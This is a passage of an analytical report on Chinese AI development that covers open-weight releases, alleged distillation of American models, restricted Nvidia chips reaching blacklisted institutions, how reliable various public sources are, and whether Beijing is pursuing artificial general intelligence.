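Open-weight release is a rival explanation, since it lets companies build on work that others have paid for. Developers that publish a model usually also explain how they trained it. Luong argues that Chinese laboratories refine one another's models and so avoid some of the cost of initial training. Open release also gives smaller companies a reputation that helps them hire staff and raise money.

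The number of Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number rose from 213 to 622. State support grew over the same years, and Luong notes that Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou put millions into open-source AI. But Meta's release of its Llama models and the excitement after ChatGPT would have encouraged Chinese developers even without that support. The Chinese government claimed 1,509 open models in July 2025, but any such total depends on what counts as a separate model and can rise quickly if it includes adapted versions of existing ones.

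Jin and colleagues looked for a link with American export controls by counting "forks", the copies that programmers make of a software project in order to change it. Around major US policy decisions, Chinese language-model projects gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week each, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference fits the idea that restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards software they could run and alter themselves. But the Chinese increase is small, at about one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and other events at the same time could have caused it.

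Open release should narrow the gaps between Chinese companies more than the gap between China and the United States, because Anthropic and OpenAI can also read DeepSeek's papers but publish much less about their own methods. It therefore better explains why China has so many good laboratories than why they are close to the American ones.

### Learning from American models

The less flattering explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. This is normal when a company uses its own models, but American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote in the journal *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, although web pages in its training data contained some.

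Anthropic published more detailed accusations in February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic could see the accounts and the questions, but not what the companies did with the answers. It also had an interest in the conclusion, because it supports strict export controls and competes with all three.

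This many exchanges would be trivial in the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens, but could matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about four times that number, and DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. On this evidence, distillation could have helped Moonshot and MiniMax substantially, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's progress.

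Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Copied answers are most useful during post-training, so the model's quick improvement is consistent with distillation, but it is equally consistent with Moonshot's researchers having found better training methods.

The hacking tests are some evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which the US government had kept from foreigners, so Moonshot could not simply have signed up and queried it millions of times. Kimi might have learned similar skills from Fable, which was easier to access. If American companies keep more of their best models private and the lag stays at a few months, distillation will look less important. If the lag grows, the chip shortage could be as much to blame as reduced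 access to those models.

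## What public sources can and cannot show

Outsiders cannot inspect Beijing's AI budget, the chips in Chinese data centres or the list of researchers who need permission to travel. They rely on documents that officials and companies wrote for other purposes and on what people are willing to tell reporters. A source that supports one claim well may be almost no use for another.

### Party texts and regulations

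A Politburo summary or a five-year plan is reliable evidence of what the leadership wants officials to hear, but weaker evidence of what they do, since a provincial government can repeat a slogan without spending anything on it. Summaries are also short, and the Party journal *Qiushi* sometimes prints a fuller version of a speech by Xi months or years later, so a subject's absence from the first summary is weak evidence that he did not discuss it.

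Translation adds errors that a reader of English cannot see. The best-known problem is the double meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but inconsistent wording also misleads. Translators call the national computing network "integrated", "unified" or "national", so a researcher who searches only in English could count one programme as three. It helps to find the Chinese phrase, check whether the same body has used it before, and see whether any tasks or deadlines go with it.

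Regulations show what officials may do, but not how often they do it. By early November 2026, there was no reported case under the technology clause of the July exit regulation. But officials restricted H200 imports without publishing any rule. Someone who read only the regulations would probably overrate the technology clause and miss the H200 restrictions.

### What Reuters found in 150 documents

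Chinese public bodies usually have to publish the results of their tenders. These notices name the buyer, product, supplier and price, so they are more specific than official speeches.

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that these documents described over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) in projects and equipment agreements built around Nvidia's restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips. The buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments.

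Reuters reached this total by adding planned investments, signed contracts and completed installations. The sums include buildings and power systems, so the total is not the value of the Nvidia chips alone. The developers of one site in Gansu expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether any had arrived.

If all 23 billion yuan went on H200s at Nvidia's price of about $27,000 each, it would buy about 125,000 chips. At the grey-market asking price of six million yuan for an eight-chip server, it would buy about 31,000. The true number must be lower, because some of the money is for concrete and electrical transformers, and some of the projects may never be finished. Even 125,000 H200s would provide less than 5% of China's official total of AI computing power.

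The Reuters review does not set an upper limit on the number of Nvidia chips in China, because Reuters could only count projects whose owners had named the chips in a public document. ByteDance and other private companies, which are among the largest buyers, do not have to publish tenders.

The presence of a restricted chip does not prove that anyone broke the law. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023, and Washington has licensed some H200 sales since January 2026. Reuters established that Chinese institutions were still basing plans on Nvidia chips in late 2026 and that some were running restricted ones, but it did not establish how the hardware had reached its users.

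In July 2025, Bloomberg found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts. Two former US officials thought the whole country had perhaps 25,000 restricted chips. Their estimate may have been too low, but projects like these often receive far fewer chips than planned.

### Two H200s in Xi'an and "one batch" in Jinan

Individual purchases are easier to check than a national total. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), another Reuters story, identifies Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an as the university whose procurement result of October 2026 listed two H200s. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the US Entity List since 2001, and the US government normally refuses licences to supply it.

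The record shows that the university's management school chose a little-known company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, to supply the chips for 874,700 yuan. Reuters reasonably treats this as a completed purchase, but the record does not show whether the chips were delivered, where the supplier got them or what the school did with them.

The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing power from Chinese companies. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth about 441,000 yuan each, for access to servers with eight H200s. The servers were for fine-tuning models and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. In April another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing on at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow.

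Readers can learn more about use from these contracts than from the management school's purchase, because the buyers described the work. Simulating airflow helps in designing missiles, but also airliners and wind turbines. The scale is also small. Eight H200s would need almost 60 years to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The records show that American export controls failed to keep these chips from a blacklisted university, but they are not evidence of a military programme to train frontier models.

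The evidence from Jinan is thinner. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes an award notice of 17 June 2026 from the city's national supercomputing centre, which Washington blacklisted in 2021. The notice lists two Nvidia products, the RTX 5090 graphics card and the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer. It gives the total price as 148,500 yuan ($22,000) and the quantity as "one batch". At the products' American launch prices of about $2,000 and $4,000, that sum would buy ten items at most.

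Nvidia makes weaker versions of the RTX 5090 for China, and the DGX Spark is on general sale there. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, points out that neither fact makes a sale to a blacklisted organisation lawful. The notice does not specify which version of the RTX 5090 the centre was buying. It is good evidence that the centre selected a supplier of Nvidia products, but it does not show that the products arrived. A few desktop machines also matter little to a supercomputing centre.

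### Company filings

Company filings are usually more careful than what executives say on stage, because executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits. But the figures can still be misread if the reader doesn't know how they are defined. *Segment Information*, edgar.tools' extract from Nvidia's annual filing, gives revenue of $19.7 billion from China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2026. Nvidia assigns this revenue by where customers have their headquarters, so the figure may include chips that a Chinese company buys for a data centre in Malaysia, but would exclude chips that a Singapore company buys and rents to Alibaba.

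Nvidia adopted this method only in 2025. It had earlier reported $17.1 billion in revenue from China for the year to January 2025, based on where it sent its bills. Under the new method, the figure for the same year is $25.0 billion, and the increase of almost $8 billion comes entirely from the change in method.

Forecasts and warnings need even more care. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it might be unable to make a competitive data-centre product that Washington would approve. If so, it said in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), it would "effectively be foreclosed" from the Chinese market. Companies include such warnings of what could happen partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

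In its results of 26 August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China for the coming quarter because it could not predict those sales. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in that quarter, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported in November. It would therefore have been wrong to read the forecast as a report of zero sales.

### A market share of zero, or 34%

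Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. The market researcher IDC estimated Nvidia's share at 34% for the first half of 2026. It counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

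| Who estimated it | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang | 2025, after the H20 restrictions | 0% | No figure |
| IDC | All of 2025 | 55% | About 20% |
| Bernstein, a brokerage | All of 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein | All of 2026 (forecast) | About 8% | About 50% |

Huang and IDC may both have been sincere. Huang was talking about what Nvidia itself could sell, when it had almost stopped selling its main Chinese product. IDC was estimating how many accelerators reached the Chinese market in a later period. Its estimate could include chips that Nvidia sold to a server maker in Taiwan, or that a dealer brought in through a third country, which Huang might not have counted as Chinese sales.

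IDC's own numbers suggest that something like this is happening. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, so it shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) gives IDC's total for 2025 as 2.2 million, which leaves about a million for the second half. Yet Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025. Licensed H200s cannot account for much of the total in the first half of 2026 either, because Nvidia had delivered none by mid-May.

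Most of the accelerators that IDC counted must therefore have been something else. They could have been weaker cards that need no licence, older chips that server makers had in stock, or smuggled chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products made up the 34%, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. The mix matters because 678,000 H20s would provide about 100 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, while the same number of H200s would provide about 670.

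Bernstein's figures, reported in the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), are hard to reconcile with IDC's. If Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators by June and none afterwards, its share for the year could fall to 8% only if China bought about 8.5 million in total, more than twice as many as in 2025. Either the forecast was badly off or the two firms are measuring different things. For example, Bernstein may measure spending instead of the number of chips, or leave out some of the weaker cards.

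None of these shares measures who supplies the chips for the best models. Li (2026) makes that distinction in the title *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. The shares also leave out chips rented abroad. According to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, this business was large enough by November 2026 for Nvidia to impose a "51% non-Chinese quota" on its rental partners.

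### Satellite images and author records

Satellite images can confirm that a data centre or chip factory exists and show how fast it is growing. In May 2025 the Financial Times used them to track the construction of three chip plants in Shenzhen, though it needed human sources to connect the plants to Huawei. Analysts can also count a data centre's cooling units to estimate how much power it could use.

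Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a data centre. Suppose the cooling equipment suggests a site of 100 megawatts. It could hold about 73,000 H100s. If it were filled with Huawei's SuperPoDs instead, it would have the computing power of only about 34,000 H100s, based on the power consumption estimated earlier. If the halls are empty, as in many of China's local data centres, it has no computing power. Infrared images can help identify empty halls, since busy computers give off heat.

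Author records, such as those used in the study of DeepSeek's researchers, show where people have published but not everywhere they have worked. Databases that leave out the Chinese characters are especially likely to mix up people who share a name.

### Unnamed officials and anonymous buyers

Most reports on Beijing's chip imports and travel approvals rely on anonymous sources, who have good reason not to be named in China. Reporters at the large news agencies usually check such claims with more than one person, but a source at a technology company may know only what an official told that company. The conflicting reports about the H200 in January 2026, which ranged from a ban to exceptions for special circumstances, could all be accurate accounts of different conversations.

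The number of articles is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, since dozens of outlets may rewrite one Reuters or Bloomberg story. Details also get lost in the rewriting. Downing puts the black-market price of a B300 "rack" at $2.8 million, while Reuters reported a dealer asking a similar sum for a single server with Blackwell chips. Such a server typically has eight chips and Nvidia's large racks have 72, so the price per chip is about $350,000 if the product is a server and about $39,000 if it is a rack. A server is more likely, because a full rack costs about $3.5 million through ordinary channels and a smuggler would be unlikely to sell it for less.

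Later events are the best check on anonymous reports. The small shipments of H200s in August 2026 make the outline of The Information's July story about a ration much more credible, though they do not prove every detail.

### What secrecy hides

Published PLA tenders leave out secret purchases, and officials hide some civilian projects too. China stopped entering its fastest supercomputers in the Top500, the main international ranking. Foreign specialists learned about at least two of them from scientific papers and conference talks.

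Public sources can also become unavailable. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut foreign universities off from some of its collections, and the financial-data company Wind restricted foreign access to some company records. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese sources, including work by Georgetown's CSET, had helped provoke the restrictions. A fall in the number of documents about a programme may mean only that officials have stopped publishing them.

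Verbal instructions leave even less of a public record. Chinese officials have long steered banks through "window guidance", in which a regulator tells a company what to do in a meeting or phone call. The method lets them change course quickly and deny that any policy existed. Outsiders have difficulty telling an order from a suggestion, and the company itself may not be sure either.

The larger a secret computing cluster is, the harder it is for a government to hide. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. One of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, several billion dollars' worth of scarce chips and a large staff, so it would be much more likely to leave traces in satellite images, supply chains or the careers of well-known researchers. The lack of such traces is weak evidence against a small secret programme and better evidence against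 a very large one.

### Selection and boasting

Foreign researchers usually search for something specific. Reuters looked for projects with restricted Nvidia chips and found them, and did the same in a separate review of 26 records that included the purchases in Xi'an. These searches cannot show how common such projects are. That would require taking a random sample of Chinese data-centre tenders and counting how many specified Nvidia, Huawei or neither. Policy documents present the same problem, because China publishes many thousands of them a year and a patient reader can find a sentence to support almost any theory of what Beijing wants.

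Chinese officials distort the record because they can benefit from doing so. A mayor, for example, gains from announcing a computing centre with 10,000 chips and seldom suffers if half of them never arrive. Companies exaggerate to attract customers, investors and subsidies.

Chinese officials' boasts and foreigners' selective quotation can reinforce each other. An American who wants tighter export controls or a larger defence budget may quote a Chinese official's boast as proof of a threat. Huang had a different reason to stress Chinese strength, since he argued that the controls were forcing Nvidia to surrender a $50 billion market to Huawei. When people with different interests all describe China as formidable, they may be repeating the same inflated claim.

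Admissions that embarrass the speaker deserve more trust. Huawei said in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips for its Chinese customers, and it had nothing obvious to gain by saying so. *PLA Daily* has complained that the armed forces' data systems are incompatible, a complaint that reflects poorly on the military.

### A scale for grading claims

Four grades are enough for most purposes:

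| Grade | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established | A document or measurement that records the fact directly, with no serious reason to doubt it | Washington licensed 879,868 AI chips for China by May 2026 |
| Well supported | Several pieces of evidence with separate origins | Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 in 2026 |
| Reported | One original source, or several that may share one | Some AI executives' families need permission to travel |
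| Inferred | Indirect evidence and a stated chain of reasoning | The travel approvals rest on the exit law of 2013 |

Grades apply to individual claims rather than whole sources, since one document can support some claims better than others. It is established that Northwestern Polytechnical University selected a supplier for two H200s. It is a reasonable inference that the chips arrived, and a somewhat weaker one that someone broke American law to get them there, because nobody has traced the supply route. Nothing in the record supports a claim that the university's management school used them for weapons research, so that claim gets no grade.

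Grades can change with new evidence. There is good evidence of a plan to install thousands of Nvidia chips at the Gansu data centre, but not that they were installed. An inspection report listing the chips' serial numbers would confirm the installation, and a large electricity bill would at least show that equipment was running at the site.

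## Whether the Chinese state is trying to build artificial general intelligence

It is hard to judge whether Beijing is trying to build AGI, because the answer depends on how one reads a Chinese term with two meanings and on what counts as trying. Chinese companies openly say they want AGI. The state funds some research under that name, but it has not announced a deadline, a budget or a central project. Analysts who have read the same documents disagree about whether this amounts to a race.

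### Two meanings of one term

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* combines *tongyong* ("general", "general-purpose" or "universal") with *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"). It can mean AGI, or more loosely any AI that handles many kinds of task, including the first version of ChatGPT, as opposed to "specialised" AI such as a program that only recognises faces.

The Politburo did not explain which meaning it intended in April 2023, so translators had to choose. Jiang and Feng, writing in the South China Morning Post, chose "AGI" and described it as a more powerful version of current AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also used "AGI" in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* and thought this was the term's first appearance in a statement attributed to Xi. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, preferred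 "general artificial intelligence" and noted that the right translation depends on context.

State newspapers then explained the term but did not settle the question. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) cites a 2023 People's Daily article that contrasted general AI with specialised AI, and concludes that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. But the quoted passage also gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and compares its reasoning to a person's. "Strong AI" is an old term for a machine with human-like intelligence, so the article partly supports the more ambitious meaning. However, its example is only a system that combines text, pictures and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, which current models do routinely. People's Daily may not have distinguished sharply between a better chatbot and a machine equal to a person, and the Politburo may not have either.

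### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

In its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, the 15th Five-Year Plan has a sentence encouraging work on agents, robots, groups of cooperating AI systems and models that handle images and sound as well as text. That sentence ends with a clause of 12 Chinese characters about "exploring" paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. EUCLERA translates the term as "general AI", and Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, as "general-purpose AI". Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), although its translators may simply have used the standard English equivalent.

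The next sentence of the official Chinese text of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) calls for developing *tongyong* large models and industry-specific ones together. The word clearly means "general-purpose" there, which suggests it means the same one sentence earlier. But Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for three years by then, so it would be odd for the state to promise to explore how to develop them. The planners probably meant something beyond existing models but did not specify how far beyond.

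Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the "first consequential national policy document" to mention AGI. This is true only if the same Chinese term meant something else in the 2017 national AI plan, or if that plan does not count as consequential. But a five-year plan guides officials across the country, so its clause on AGI matters more than one item in a research agenda.

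Still, "explore" is a weak verb in a Chinese plan. The planners also use it for introducing spring and autumn school holidays. They are much firmer about other technologies:

| Subject | What the plan asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Chips, basic software, machine tools and several other technologies | "Extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
| Fault-tolerant universal quantum computers | Develop them |
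| A reusable heavy-lift rocket | Develop it |
| A "brain-inspired general intelligence system" | Build it |
| Very large AI computing clusters | Study the case for building them |
| *Tongyong rengong zhineng* | Explore paths to it |

The brain-inspired system is the best evidence in the plan for a state AGI project. Researchers who build such systems try to copy how brains learn, which could be a route to AGI that does not rely on large language models. But the planners gave no date or specification, and they listed the system under brain science, alongside treatments for brain disease. In a separate entry on AI, they called for chips, software, better model designs and safety research, but did not mention general intelligence. The plan therefore shows that AGI research has official approval, but not that it is a top priority.

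### Local plans with AGI in the title

Beijing's city government put artificial general intelligence in the titles of two documents within weeks of the Politburo's 2023 statement, though their contents were mostly practical. According to Heide, the city called its need for compute "urgent" and planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, with subsidies and probably priority access for the city's model developers. Nine organisations would start sharing training data. The city also wanted research on making AI follow human intentions, and security reviews of models that could sway public opinion.

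Analysts interpret these documents differently. Heide saw a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building. Johnson calls the city's measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable, and points to a passage on "exploring new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Chan finds that the measures hardly differ from support for ordinary AI. Chan's view fits most of the measures, because any large-model industry needs compute and data. But the passage Johnson cites suggests that the city wanted more than chatbots.

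According to Johnson, Shanghai's notice of April 2025 divided AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Applying AI to science does not require a machine that matches people at most tasks, so Shanghai seems to have used the term as a label for advanced AI in general. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition that attracted more than 120 companies and launched a centre for using the technology in industry. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, however, argues that Wuhan's programmes support China's progress towards general AI by exposing AI to real-world problems.

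Local officials have an incentive to use whatever term the Politburo has just used, so the number of AGI programmes is a poor measure of how many people are trying to build AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a clearer case, because its founder openly pursues human-like intelligence. According to its brochure, the institute set up a national key laboratory for general AI with Peking University in 2023. In 2024 it released Tongtong, a "general intelligent person" in the form of a little girl, which Beijing's government mentioned in its annual work report. The state therefore funds some work on AGI, but how much it cares about achieving AGI soon is disputed.

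### Three arguments about Beijing's aims

Johnson makes the fullest case that AGI is a top priority, in a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. He argues that the Party has treated general intelligence as a research goal in its documents since 2017, and that leaders regard breakthroughs and widespread use of AI as parts of one strategy. Under the new nationwide system, the state expects companies to turn its goals into products. On this view, AI Plus, which looks like a programme for spreading AI, is also part of the pursuit of AGI.

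Use and research plausibly support each other, since customers bring in money and data for better models. Johnson's argument is weaker where officials did not mention AGI. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" and that the 2025 study session amounted to a "tacit endorsement", but the headline of the official report on that session, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications". Johnson also describes the AI Plus targets as "AGI-linked", but the State Council defined them as adoption rates for devices, agents and other applications. His theory would be very hard to disprove if documents counted as support whether or not they mentioned AGI.

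Chan argues that Beijing is not racing to AGI. Officials rarely mention it, set target dates for adoption rather than for new abilities, and treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They do not seem to expect AGI soon, or to believe that the first country to build it would keep a permanent lead. In *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary for the Washington think tank Brookings, he describes competition over efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. For example, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself.

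The emphasis on efficiency is poor evidence for Chan's conclusion, because a company that wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would also work hard on efficiency. Chan himself attributes the emphasis partly to export controls. Arcesati disagrees with part of his account, writing that Beijing sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology".

A 2026 article in The Wire China, a business magazine, argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shocked outsiders who had taken Beijing's focus on deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. The argument depends on a country being able to spread today's AI and build better AI at the same time, and Chinese companies have plainly done both. But private investors paid for most of that work, so the models are better evidence of the companies' ambitions than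 of the state's.

The Wire China had also published the opposing case, in September 2025. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* called the story of a race "powerful, yet misleading". The two articles are compatible if this one is about the government and the other is about companies. In *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by AGI and who they mean by China. She gives the example of an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokingly describes itself as "all about bubbles".

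### Where the state's computing power goes

China has mostly spread its chips out, whereas a government in a hurry to reach AGI by enlarging today's models would gather them in a few places and give them to its best teams. Chan cites an article in which Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, described the national computing network as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered capacity. Chan also sees no sign that Beijing is taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's 2025 speech found that the government was widening access to compute instead of backing "handpicked AGI champions".

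But this test can only detect an attempt that needs enormous computing power. Brain-inspired research, including the Beijing institute's, may need fewer chips. Chan acknowledges elsewhere that laboratories backed by local governments, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, play a key role in basic research. A state that doubted that large language models would lead to AGI could support a dozen such laboratories for 20 years without building a giant cluster. The way Beijing distributes compute is therefore strong evidence that it is not running a crash programme, but does little to rule out a long-term interest in AGI.

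### Looking for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme to reach AGI, similar to the Manhattan Project. That project built the first atomic bombs with a single chain of command, secret sites and about 130,000 workers at its peak. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that proposals for such a programme usually assume China is racing towards AGI too.

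Nobody has documented a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Chan thinks a secret one is unlikely, partly because officials, state think tanks and companies all use the term in public. That is weak evidence, since a secret project can exist inside an open field of research. A halt in publishing may be a better clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still publish their methods.

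China's closest equivalent to the Manhattan Project is in chipmaking. People familiar with its secret effort to build an EUV machine made that comparison to Reuters in 2025. The effort fits the Five-Year Plan's firmer wording on chips. Building AGI may require China to make advanced chips first, but it also wants them for phones, cars and weapons, and would be trying to make them even if nobody had thought of AGI.

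### What the H200 ration implies

If Hong Kong really holds 600,000 H200s, letting them into the mainland would add about 590 EFLOPS, equal to almost a quarter of China's official total for AI computing power. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought whoever built it first would keep a lasting advantage, would have good reason to let them in. Beijing has let in only a small number, mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers.

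The ration on H200s is good evidence against a race only if officials would otherwise have had a reason to hurry. They would have had to believe that AGI was near, that arriving first was decisive, that more H200s would bring it closer and that the chips were safe to use. The ration suggests that they doubted at least one of these things, but it doesn't show which. If they expect AGI in 2035, for example, a Chinese chip industry would be worth more to them than one large delivery from Nvidia. They also let leading developers have some H200s for training, as a government that cared about the frontier would. The policy is therefore much stronger evidence against a belief in imminent AGI than against AGI as a long-term aim.

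Chan argued in February 2026 that a sudden change in any of three policies would be a reason to reconsider. All three had shifted a little by December:

| Possible sign of a race | February 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importing as many Nvidia chips as possible | Beijing was approving some purchases cautiously | H200s remained scarce, but officials had signalled that companies could buy the slower RTX Pro 5500 |
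| Centralising compute | No sign of it | MIIT planned clusters of 100,000 or more chips, but there was still no sign of a state takeover |
| Closing the best models | Leading laboratories were publishing them | Regulators had discussed limits without issuing a rule, and Alibaba had kept Qwen4-Max closed |

None of these changes was sudden, and each has a more ordinary explanation. China is short of chips, its companies need large clusters to compete, and Alibaba can charge more for a model that customers cannot download.

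### Founders and officials

Chinese founders talk about AGI much less cautiously than officials do. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English letters, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. Yang Zhilin said he named Moonshot after its mission to reach AGI. In autumn 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and predicted that AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself.

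Talk of AGI also helps a company recruit staff and raise money, and it often refers to something less dramatic than the American idea of AGI. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. An official who wants AI in every factory could share that goal without expecting AI to transform the world overnight.

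In January 2026 several of these companies met at Tsinghua University for a summit called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that the summit's organiser, Tang Jie of Zhipu, recalled asking since 2019 whether machines could be made to think, "even just a little bit". Chan quotes Yao Shunyu of Tencent telling the summit that once someone has shown that a technical route works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. If officials agree with Yao, they have little reason to spend heavily to be first, although following quickly is still a way of trying to reach AGI.

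Officials have occasionally used the term AGI as well. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* describes 2023 remarks by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, who expected AI, particularly AGI, to merge with biological, physical and digital systems. Premier Li Qiang's March 2026 work report did not mention AGI, even though the Five-Year Plan came out at the same time. Costigan infers that Beijing considers AGI worth exploring over several years but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

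Johnson treats Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu's prediction as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but this inference would require evidence that officials share or direct Alibaba's goals. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and report that the state is expected to support it, but the known state stakes are small and recent. The government at least tolerates founders who talk about AGI. For example, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, who has explained his own route to AGI, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in early 2026.

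### Did the models of 2026 change minds?

American models that can find and exploit software flaws have changed how Chinese security officials talk about AI. But security minister Chen Yixin's September article discussed these models in the context of cyberattacks, and he did not call for China to build AGI. Zhou Hongyi's demand for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos was also about cyberattacks. The reported talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models suggest that some officials now think the best models are too valuable or dangerous to share, though they could think so without believing that AGI is near.

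AI also solved well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. These results could have impressed Chinese leaders more than another good chatbot would, because a new proof requires original reasoning, but it is unclear whether they did. The programmes that MIIT and the NDRC published in the autumn kept their earlier emphasis on computing power and practical uses. Such plans take months to draft, so they could easily lag behind a change in the leaders' views. The government's work report in March 2027 will be a better test, especially if it mentions AGI for the first time.

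### What each answer implies for Washington

Americans who believe in an AGI race with China reason that AGI would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, that China is trying to build it, and that the United States must therefore build it first. Chan describes this "race to the bomb" logic among officials in the Biden administration and says it became a key reason for the chip export controls. American AI companies make similar arguments. OpenAI, which has an interest in policies that help it build faster, has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", as cited by ChinaTalk.

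Those who doubt that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence infer that the United States is taking large risks to beat an opponent with a different goal. The Brookings commentary warns that spending on data centres could crowd out other kinds of AI development, and recommends more support for open models and technical standards. An American crash programme might also lead Beijing to start its own.

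Both sides put too much weight on what Beijing currently intends. If AGI would be decisive, the United States has a reason to want it first even if Chinese leaders are not interested yet, because they could change their minds as soon as someone showed it was possible. If nobody knows how to control AGI, building it faster could be a mistake even if China is racing. The chip controls also have a military purpose that does not depend on AGI.

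### Limits by agreement

The same disagreement affects how people expect China to respond to a treaty limiting advanced AI. Those who think China is racing to build AGI expect it to refuse, or to sign and then cheat. If it is not racing, as others believe, it would give up little by promising not to build AGI, and they can point to Xi's call in July 2026 for AI to remain under human control.

If the United States alone paused AI development, China's abilities would matter more than its intentions. China's released models are roughly two to seven months behind American ones. During a one-year pause, Chinese companies might well reach today's frontier without special state effort, although they would still be short of chips and would have no newer American models to learn from. An agreement would therefore need to bind Chinese companies even if their government had no interest in AGI.

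Because Beijing emphasises adoption, it would find a cap on the largest training runs easier to accept than a ban on improving the models that hospitals and factories use. The cap might do little harm to AI Plus, at least for a few years, but the ban would damage the whole programme and Beijing would probably reject it.

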